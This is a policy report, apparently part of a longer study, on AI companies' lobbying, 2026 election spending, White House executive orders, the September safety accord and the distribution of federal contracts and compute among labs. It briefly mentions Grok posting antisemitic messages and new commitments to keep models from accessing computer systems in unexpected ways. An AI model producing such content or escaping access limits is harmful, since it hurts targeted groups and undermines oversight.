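By the second quarter of 2026, those three companies, together with Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, were paying 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress. Issue One found that 31 of these lobbyists worked for outside firms with at least two of the six companies as clients. A firm that represents both Google and OpenAI can easily help them oppose the same state law, but it would have a conflict of interest if Google asked it to stop the government from favouring OpenAI.

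Many other organisations lobby on AI too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

### What the filings leave out

A filing lists the subjects a company lobbied on and the parts of government it contacted, but not which officials it spoke to or what it asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a listed subject does not show whether the company supports or opposes a proposal. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both report lobbying on export controls, but Anthropic has publicly called for tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia has opposed them.

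Lobbying filings omit most of what a founder does in Washington. The law generally requires people to register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client. Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, can therefore call the president without registering.

Federal filings can also miss lobbying in the states, where companies get many of their permits for power plants and data centres. ProPublica found that Musk had promised his lobbyists in Texas, who included former advisers to the governor, between about $400,000 and nearly $1 million for one year's work.

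Gifts to the president's projects are missing too. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were on the White House's list of donors to President Trump's new ballroom. Public Citizen's *Banquet of Greed* compares the ballroom donors' political spending with their federal contracts and the enforcement cases against them. The comparison shows why a company might want the president's goodwill, but not whether donating helped the company gain it.

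Even complete figures would be a poor measure of influence, because companies often spend more when they are in trouble. Anthropic's lobbying spending reached a record in the quarter when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it, and then rose again. Meta spends the most, yet members of both parties in Congress frequently criticize it over child safety. This pattern may help explain why Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no link between a side's resources and its success.

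Current spending is also a poor guide to what the firms could spend. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 it earned. Ten times that would still be only about $1 for every $800, so Anthropic could easily afford it if the government threatened to give Anthropic's computing power to a competitor.

It matters more whether the firms would use their lobbyists against favouritism. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Anthropic's latest filing covers child safety, export controls and who pays for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI's covers copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Nvidia's includes competition policy, which might cover the treatment of rival labs, but none of these subjects is clearly about favouritism.

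Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI lobbying was as much about winning government support as about preventing regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). A company seeking such support may hope that the government will favour it over other developers.

### Election money in 2026

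Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light national rules for AI that would override state laws. It raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its Think Big branch is for Democratic candidates, and its American Mission branch is for Republicans. A linked nonprofit runs advertisements on AI policy and does not have to name its donors.

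Public First Action supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. Scripps News reports that it raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

Meta set up two super PACs in 2025. One, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged tens of millions of dollars to state candidates who favour the industry, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). The other concentrates on California. Neither would do much to stop a president from favouring one of Meta's competitors, because state politicians have little say over federal contracts or the Defense Production Act.

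Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published after the vote on 3 November. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* add details of particular races:

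| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York House primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him | Lost |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | More than $4.1 million for her | – | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Montana House, and Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina House | More than $500,000 in support | – | Both lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Florida House | More than $300,000 for him in the primaries | – | Won |
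| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina House primary | – | More than $1.6 million for her | Won |
| Scott Wiener, California House | – | $3 million to a group supporting him | Won |

OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing sides in the Bores primary. Bores had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

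Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats and would probably have won without it. When Bloomberg counted, 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still uncalled, against ten of 17 for Public First. Leading the Future's losses in close races are more informative, such as Graham's defeat in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

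Winning candidates may not do what their donors want. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Both networks pulled back before the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. A lab's staff can therefore limit how its leaders use their money, at least when the campaign is public.

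Musk spent far more than both networks together. He put over $445 million into the election, about half of it to help Republicans in Texas. Democrats won nearly every statewide race there, according to Miller and colleagues. Musk had also been Trump's largest donor in 2024, giving at least $250 million. His spending may still have earned him goodwill in the White House, since a president can be grateful for support even when the candidates it backed lose.

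These campaigns were mostly about how strictly to regulate AI and whether federal rules should replace state ones, and none was about whether the government should favour one lab. The labs' leaders were already funding opposite sides on those regulatory questions. Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI might still unite against a favour to OpenAI, but they would have to do so after two years of funding different politicians.

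### The new Congress

Democrats won the House and take control of it in January 2027. Their committee chairs can then demand testimony from technology executives and documents from their companies. Miller and colleagues quote Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, as saying that the majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

This hurts companies that had relied on Republican allies in the House, but it also makes some kinds of favouritism harder. A president who wanted Congress to pay for a national project at one lab would need support from a House majority that distrusts both him and the industry. In late October, House progressives proposed a resolution against any bailout of AI companies if the boom collapses. Members who oppose rescuing the whole industry would be unlikely to subsidise a single company in it. If the House blocked such a subsidy,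 it would be more because Democrats distrust the industry than because of Google's or Meta's influence.

A House hostile to the president could also help a company that the government had left out. The company could give a committee evidence that the president had favoured its competitor, and the committee could investigate. An investigation would embarrass the president, but it would not undo a favour he had granted on his own authority.

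### Access to the president

In 2026 Trump named Zuckerberg, Andreessen, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to his council of science and technology advisers. Issue One notes that Zuckerberg's appointment came hours after juries in California and New Mexico found Meta negligent in cases about harm to children.

The four have different interests in the AI race. If Trump asked them about backing OpenAI, Zuckerberg would have the clearest reason to object. Ellison's company builds data centres for OpenAI, and Andreessen's firm has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Huang's successors at Nvidia might prefer many competing customers to a single very powerful one, but they would still sell the chips. The council therefore lets the technology industry put its views to the White House, but OpenAI's rivals don't have a united position on it.

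David Sacks, a venture capitalist, joined the White House in 2025 as its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and became co-chair of the science council in March 2026. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Issue One says the order empowered Sacks to organise the effort. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but according to Issue One, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in companies connected with AI. An investor with so many holdings benefits from light rules for the whole industry and has less reason to back any single lab.

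Other officials came from the industry. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had worked for Scale AI, a data company in which Meta later bought a large stake. Sriram Krishnan, who joined the White House as an adviser on AI policy, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm. Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's project to cut federal spending and staff, until May 2025, and recruited many of its workers from among his associates. Former employees often know their old company's products and staff best, so they may favour it without any lobbying. But they may leave government long before a decision about a national project.

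Some executives can get help from the White House without holding an official post. In July 2026 the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety, Issue One reports. Two months earlier, calls from technology leaders, allegedly including Musk, had helped persuade Trump to withdraw an executive order on frontier AI. In both cases the companies wanted the government to leave them alone, and no competitor stood to lose. A favour to one lab would put some of these executives, who can each reach the president directly, on opposite sides.

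### What voters think

Political scientists such as Culpepper expect companies to lose influence when the public pays attention, as it was doing with AI by late 2026. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in how they voted. The question covered AI and data centres together, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills. Voters can also call several issues major factors, and polls before the election suggested that few ranked AI near the top.

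Earlier surveys found milder views of data centres and strong support for regulation. In March 2026 the Pew Research Center found that about a third of Americans thought data centres did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life, according to Fortune (2026). Issue One cites a finding that roughly 80 per cent of Americans want rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slow development. The figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults. The question mentioned slower development, so the result is more convincing than if respondents had been asked only whether AI should have rules.

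Public attention seems to have limited the firms in the election. The two super PAC networks kept most of their money out of close general elections, and Democrats across the country won with campaigns against the industry. Public attention had less effect in the White House. Trump signed the order against state AI laws despite the support for regulation, and kept Zuckerberg and Pichai away from the Senate hearing when their companies were already unpopular. A president who cannot run again has less to fear from voters, and his party had not yet lost the House when he made those decisions.

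These polls are little help in judging what voters think of favouritism, because the pollsters didn't ask whether the government should own an AI company or choose one as its partner. A voter who thinks AI is harmful might want the government to take control of a lab, or might object to spending any public money on one. Opponents of a favour to OpenAI could probably win over voters who object to the spending, but could lose those who want a takeover if the president presented the plan as a way to bring AI under public control.

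### What the government can do to the firms

The same firms depend on government decisions, so opposing the president could seriously harm them. The longest-running threat is antitrust law. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

Google lost its antitrust case over search in August 2024 and another, over online advertising, in April 2025. In September 2025, the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors, which could include AI labs. The Justice Department had also originally asked that Google be made to sell its shares in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025, after Anthropic warned that a forced sale would hurt it. Google's freedom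 to invest in a competing lab has therefore depended partly on what the Justice Department chose to ask for.

Meta did better when a federal judge dismissed the case against it in November 2025. Lau and colleagues report that the judge found Meta was not a monopolist because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed in January 2026. Zuckerberg had sought Trump's favour for months before the ruling, but the decision was up to the judge. The administration has more control over whether to continue the appeal, and a settlement could be worth far more to Meta than the $26 million it spent on lobbying in 2025.

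The government can also threaten a company with a new investigation. In autumn 2026 the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae. This gives neither company an advantage over the other unless the commission drops one of the inquiries.

xAI has already had help from the Justice Department in court. The Revolving Door Project reports that the department sided with the company in its lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, and asked a court to dismiss a suit by the NAACP, a civil rights group, over air pollution from xAI's power plants in Tennessee and Mississippi. A victory in Colorado would help every developer. The pollution case mainly concerns xAI, which could keep its data centres running while a competitor waits for permits. Yet other labs want quick power for their own data centres and might welcome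 a lenient precedent, so they have little reason to complain.

Export licences give officials even more direct control. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Its lobbying spending had grown nearly eightfold that year, and Issue One credits it with several major policy wins. But the licences also suited the president, who wanted revenue and American sales abroad. Tariffs offer similar opportunities, because AI companies import much of their equipment and the president can grant exemptions to some products or buyers.

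In June 2025, a few months after Musk had paid to help elect him, Trump quarrelled with Musk and threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. According to press reports, officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. Trump did not carry out the threat, and the two men later reconciled. Musk's donations had not prevented the threat, but the government's dependence on SpaceX's rockets made it hard to carry out.

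## The executive order withdrawn in May 2026 and the rules that followed

Executives' access to the president drew the most attention in May 2026, when Trump called off an executive order on frontier AI about three hours before he was due to sign it. Several news outlets attributed the decision to last-minute calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, by then a former White House adviser. Twelve days later, Trump signed almost the same order.

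### What the draft proposed

Officials drafted the order partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws and combine them into sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic had refused to release it to the public. The Commerce Department already had agreements with frontier labs to test their models before release. The draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a more formal system:

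1. Officials would design a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models".
2. A lab could ask whether its new model was covered. If it was, the lab could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The lab and the government would choose those partners together. The partners would get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

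No lab had to take part, and one clause ruled out using the order to create a licence or permit requirement. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft did not specify what the government should do if it found a model dangerous. The system was a very mild form of partial control, open to every lab on the same terms.

### The two days before the signing

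The White House sent the draft order to companies late on Tuesday 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). On Wednesday it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on Thursday afternoon. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg said they could not attend.

Officials thought Sacks supported the order. But on Wednesday night he began to warn that the voluntary review could one day become mandatory, according to an AFP report in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Accounts differ on when he raised this with Trump. Gizmodo relays a Politico report that they spoke on Wednesday night, while AFP describes a call on Thursday morning that surprised White House staff. They may have spoken both times. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*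 reports that Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that some executives were already flying to Washington on Thursday when the White House cancelled the ceremony. Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he worried it "could have been a blocker".

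Musk denied having pressed for the cancellation. He wrote on X that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg and Trump had talked only afterwards. Conversations after the cancellation could still have affected whether the order came back and in what form. The evidence about Sacks is firmer, because the press accounts agree that he objected before Trump cancelled.

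The labs took different positions on the order. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported it. This fits the company's public stance, since it published its own proposal for a federal framework on 2 June. Khan (2026) analyses that proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### The order Trump signed

Trump signed the revised order in private on 2 June. The table compares the leaked draft with the official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

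| Subject | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners get a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licences and permits | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Who decides which models count | The NSA's director | The NSA's director |
| Who chooses trusted partners | The lab and the government | The lab and the government |
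| Treasury | Helps design the review and sets up a centre for fixing software flaws | The same |
| Commerce | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |

The shorter review benefited the labs. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which six models came out, so a lab could have lost its lead during a 90-day wait. A lab that joined a voluntary system would also release its models later than one that stayed out. According to AFP, companies had asked for 14 days. The cut from 90 days to 30 gave them 60 of the 76 days they wanted removed.

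In both versions, the 30-day period comes before the lab gives the model to trusted partners, though press reports often describe it as a wait before public release. Neither version limits how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the total delay could be longer than a month.

The signed order did not address Sacks's main objection. If he feared that a later president would make the voluntary review compulsory, he still had the same reason to worry. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, lists only two notable differences from the draft: the shorter period and the commerce secretary's role. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vice President Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, and called the result "a minor win for the tech industry".

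### Why Trump withdrew the draft

Semafor's sources said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks were able to persuade the White House to call off the signing because they had allies who wanted AI to advance faster, including officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office.

A source told Axios that Trump withdrew the order mainly because he "just hates regulation". Another source, from the technology industry, asked why the Treasury would lead on software flaws when other agencies had more expertise, but did not claim that this was the reason for the withdrawal. According to SiliconANGLE, Politico reported that the chief executives' absence from the ceremony also played a part.

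The order of 2 June helps to test these explanations:

- **Industry pressure** fits the shorter review, which companies had asked for. Officials might also have offered it simply to give Trump a reason to sign.
- **Trump's dislike of regulation** cannot be the whole explanation, because he signed an order with nearly the same rules. He had not changed his general view. In November he declared that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A president with that view could accept a voluntary review, but the May draft was voluntary too.
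- **The Treasury's role** is an unlikely reason, because the department kept all of it.
- **The guest list** is hard to judge. Trump signed without a ceremony, which might mean that he did not care about one or that he wanted to avoid a second embarrassment.

Call logs would show whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he decided. Dated drafts from the 12 days between the two versions would show who asked for the 30-day limit. It would also help to know whether Trump had doubts about the order before Wednesday night. The public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, but a House committee could ask the companies for theirs much sooner.

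The first two explanations probably both apply. The White House is unlikely to have invited five companies' leaders if Trump had already decided against signing, so something changed his mind late. Sacks's objection is the most likely cause, and a president who already distrusted regulation would have been more receptive to it.

Other people wanted the order signed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a group in the administration that took the risks of frontier models seriously. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to make testing mandatory. This pressure may explain why the delay lasted less than two weeks.

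### Whether the June order treats labs alike

The June order names no company, but it lets officials make several decisions that could help one lab more than another. The NSA's test is classified, so a lab whose model the agency designates may be unable to check whether a competitor's model would have met the same threshold. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

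Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that giving officials a say in who becomes a trusted partner lets them "pick winners and losers". They mainly have in mind organisations that would be less prepared for new cyberattacks without early access to models. The choice of partners could also affect AI labs. Google and Microsoft develop AI models and also protect a great deal of other companies' software, so they would be natural partners. Either might then see a competitor's model weeks before its public release.

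The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, states, hospitals, banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". If only one or two labs had such models, this help could bring them customers their rivals could not reach. A lab might then want its model designated as covered, even though the designation brings a review.

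The White House may have treated OpenAI differently from other developers on state law. Semafor reported that it had given the company a "green light" to seek AI rules in the states, despite Trump's earlier order against state laws he considered too burdensome. Laws that OpenAI helped to write would also bind its competitors. But Semafor relied on unnamed sources, and its report does not establish that the White House refused the same permission to anyone else.

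### The September accord

On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies jointly promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and their executives agreed to meet regularly to set best practices.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

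All six signatories made the same commitments, but these may not be equally strict in practice because each company hires its own auditor. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent compute to other labs, are not signatories.

An arrangement like this could favour the signatories as a group. Daws (2026) notes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Google can easily pay for an audit team, but the same team might take a large share of a small lab's budget. The Aeronautical Society made a similar complaint about large manufacturers and the patent pool in 1917. Standards that kept small labs out would still leave Google, OpenAI and the others competing with each other.

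### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and the charter lists Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants, according to Hindustan Times.

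The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes part of its job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for its recommendations, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The members discussed no new laws or rules, but they divided up the work:

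| Task | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the September accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents at labs | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| Study of AI risks | Sacks |

The task force asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, to write a study that could shape the next set of rules. Sacks will therefore lead the study, five months after he objected to the last set of rules. One of its three subjects is "model control and accountability". Zuckerberg sits on the council, and PC Gamer also lists the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as a member. People from Meta and Google could thus help write advice on how the government should oversee their competitors. That influence would last longer than the influence of a phone call,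 though Zuckerberg and Brin might disagree about what to advise.

Michael's job creates another possible conflict. He will design the system labs will use to warn the government about their failures, and he works for the Pentagon, which buys AI models from those labs and has clashed with Anthropic over how the models are used. If the Pentagon could see every lab's reports, a lab that reported more candidly than its rivals might look like a riskier supplier.

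For now, labs report voluntarily. Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). A mandate would probably need an act of Congress, unless Trump used the Defense Production Act as Biden did in 2023. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

In October, the task force's leaders sent all AI companies the same warning that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate corrections. The first incident they dealt with involved Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Clayton told the company to help those affected, fix their systems and prevent a repeat. One case cannot show whether the government singles out Anthropic, and a better test would be to compare the government's response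 with how officials handle a similar incident at xAI or OpenAI.

Enforcement leaves more room for unequal treatment, because officials at the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department could pursue one lab and ignore similar conduct by another. Clayton said that one or the other agency would pursue any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with him, aimed at foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud.

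In the latest step, US administration officials met the six signatories of the accord on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to announce by then how they would keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines are the same for every company, but they will be easier to meet for a lab that has already built such controls.

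### Blocking a rule and blocking a favour

The withdrawal in May supports the first part of the deterrence claim, that leading figures in technology have political influence. A few conversations apparently stopped an executive order within a day, without help from Congress or the courts. Rivals would have to stop many favours to a single lab in the same way.

The order's withdrawal is weaker evidence that rivals could stop the government from favouring one developer, because the order offered no developer a special benefit. OpenAI supported it but would have gained no contract or compute from it, so the company had little reason to fight hard for a signing that week. If Trump were about to give OpenAI priority access to the country's data centres, Altman would be calling him too, to argue for the plan.

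The objectors could also appeal to something Trump already wanted, by arguing that a review would slow American labs and help China. An official who wanted to favour one lab could cite China too, and Google or Meta would then have to persuade the president that competition among several labs was a better way to stay ahead. Trump was also not strongly committed to the May order, whereas the deterrence claim has to hold for a president who wants to go ahead. Even though he had doubts, the objectors won only a short delay and a shorter review.

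The companies also had warning of the order, because the White House sent them the draft two days before the ceremony and invited their leaders to watch Trump sign it. By contrast, officials could grant one lab a quick export licence, or quietly drop an investigation into it, without telling its competitors beforehand.

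## How contracts, compute and ownership stakes have been shared out

Contracts, computing programmes and share purchases are easier to trace than export licences or dropped investigations. The table lists ten cases since January 2025 in which the federal government gave, or could have given, one AI developer something its competitors lacked. A dash under "Objections" means no rival is known to have objected, though one may have complained in private.

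| Date | Decision | Value | Recipients | Objections from rivals | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | White House launch of Stargate | Up to $500 billion, all private | OpenAI and partners | Musk said the money wasn't there | Trump stood by it |
| May 2025 | Backing for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts planned | OpenAI and partners, for the first gigawatt | Musk reportedly tried to block it | Trump went ahead without xAI |
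| June–July 2025 | Pentagon prototype agreements | Up to $200 million each | OpenAI, then Anthropic, Google and xAI | – | More suppliers followed |
| August–September 2025 | Civilian purchasing deals | Nominal prices or free | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Meta | – | Agencies could try several models |
| November 2025 | Federal backstop for AI financing | None | None | – | Sacks ruled it out |
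| December 2025 | GenAI.mil | Undisclosed | Google | – | The Pentagon added xAI and OpenAI |
| December 2025 | Genesis Mission agreements | No fixed sum | 24 organisations | – | Three companies pledged over $1 billion |
| May 2026 | Agreements for classified networks | Undisclosed | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others | – | Several suppliers replaced one |
| May 2026 | Energy Department arrangement with Reflection | Use of federal compute | Reflection | – | Reflection supplies the national laboratories |
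| From June 2026 | Talks on federal shareholdings | 5 per cent of each firm suggested | None | Microsoft and Meta were cold | No announced stake in a lab by 1 December |

### Military contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. Four weeks later it announced agreements with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's agreement committed only about $2 million at the start. Even the full $200 million is only slightly more than Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter of 2026.

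xAI's award was the surprising one, because its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages only days earlier. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the company had won it, and cited a press report that xAI was a late addition. If so, Musk's connections may have helped. That would be political weight working in favour of sharing, though by a different route from the one the deterrence claim describes. A well-connected company would have got itself added to the list without having to stop an award to OpenAI.

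In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the only model at first. The Pentagon announced later that month that it would add xAI's models, and in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT. Staff had only a few weeks to build their routines around Gemini, so Google's head start probably mattered little.

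Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was reportedly the only frontier model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, mainly through Amazon's cloud and the data company Palantir. Anthropic had got its models cleared for secret work before its competitors did, and their political influence did not prevent this. In February 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements with xAI and OpenAI for classified use as it moved to exclude Anthropic from defence work. In May it announced a longer list of suppliers, including Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, and said it wanted to avoid being locked in to one vendor.

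The Pentagon had good reason to be wary of relying on one company after falling out with the only AI lab on its classified networks. It had already seen the problems with choosing a single supplier in the dispute over its JEDI cloud-computing contract.

### Civilian purchasing

The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, made deals with most of the large developers in August and September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1, Google 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. Microsoft offered some agencies its AI assistant free for a year, and Meta's Llama models were already free.

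No company could expect to make money at these prices. The labs presumably wanted federal employees to get used to their products before the introductory terms ran out. A lab that feared OpenAI's head start could cut its own price, which was far cheaper than lobbying against OpenAI's deal and didn't risk annoying the president. The government would have saved almost nothing by excluding any of the labs.

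### Stargate and the Abu Dhabi campus

Two disputes over data centres come closer to testing the deterrence claim, because in each, a politically powerful rival objected to a specific benefit for OpenAI.

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump launched Stargate at the White House with Altman, Ellison and Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Their companies and a fourth main backer, the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX, planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. The government contributed no money, but Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity, and the launch made OpenAI look like his preferred lab.

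Musk, then an official and Trump's largest donor, wrote on X that Stargate's backers "don't actually have the money", which Altman denied. Trump told reporters that the criticism didn't bother him and attributed it to Musk's hatred of one of the people involved.

The second dispute began in May 2025, when Trump visited the Gulf. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco joined the project for its first gigawatt. The campus needed American chips, which required US export approval.

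According to the Wall Street Journal, Musk learned shortly before the trip that Altman would benefit from the deal. Musk told G42 that Trump would not approve it unless xAI was included, and complained to White House officials, who looked at the terms again. Trump went ahead without xAI.

Musk had more access to the president than almost any other executive, but he still failed. Although he was a rival, he seems to have been bargaining for a share of the project more than trying to stop it.

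The Abu Dhabi case is a limited test. Musk had a long personal feud with Altman, which made his objections easier to dismiss, and he apparently acted alone. OpenAI also had the support of Nvidia, which expected to sell the chips, and Oracle, which expected to run data centres, and both companies' leaders had access to Trump. The remaining four gigawatts left room for other American companies, and nobody proposed taking compute away from xAI. A plan to give OpenAI Musk's Memphis data centres would have met far stronger resistance.

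### The Genesis Mission

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department, which owns 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers, runs it. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. Meta was not among them, but the agreements mostly set out plans to cooperate and gave nobody exclusive rights.

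*OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD were together committing over $1 billion to Trump's science programme, and that the government was expected to announce another $100 million. The government was cutting research budgets and wanted the owners of chips and data centres to carry most of the cost. Officials who need contributions have a reason not to exclude any lab, since each is a potential donor. But a large contribution might still earn a lab goodwill that helps it elsewhere.

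The department's arrangement with Reflection is more selective. Reflection develops open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Reflection will provide models that the department can customise with its own data, and will use the department's compute as its models spread across Genesis research projects. The announcement called the company the "foundational intelligence layer" for the national laboratories. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, argued that scientists can't do research with a closed model because they need to take it apart.

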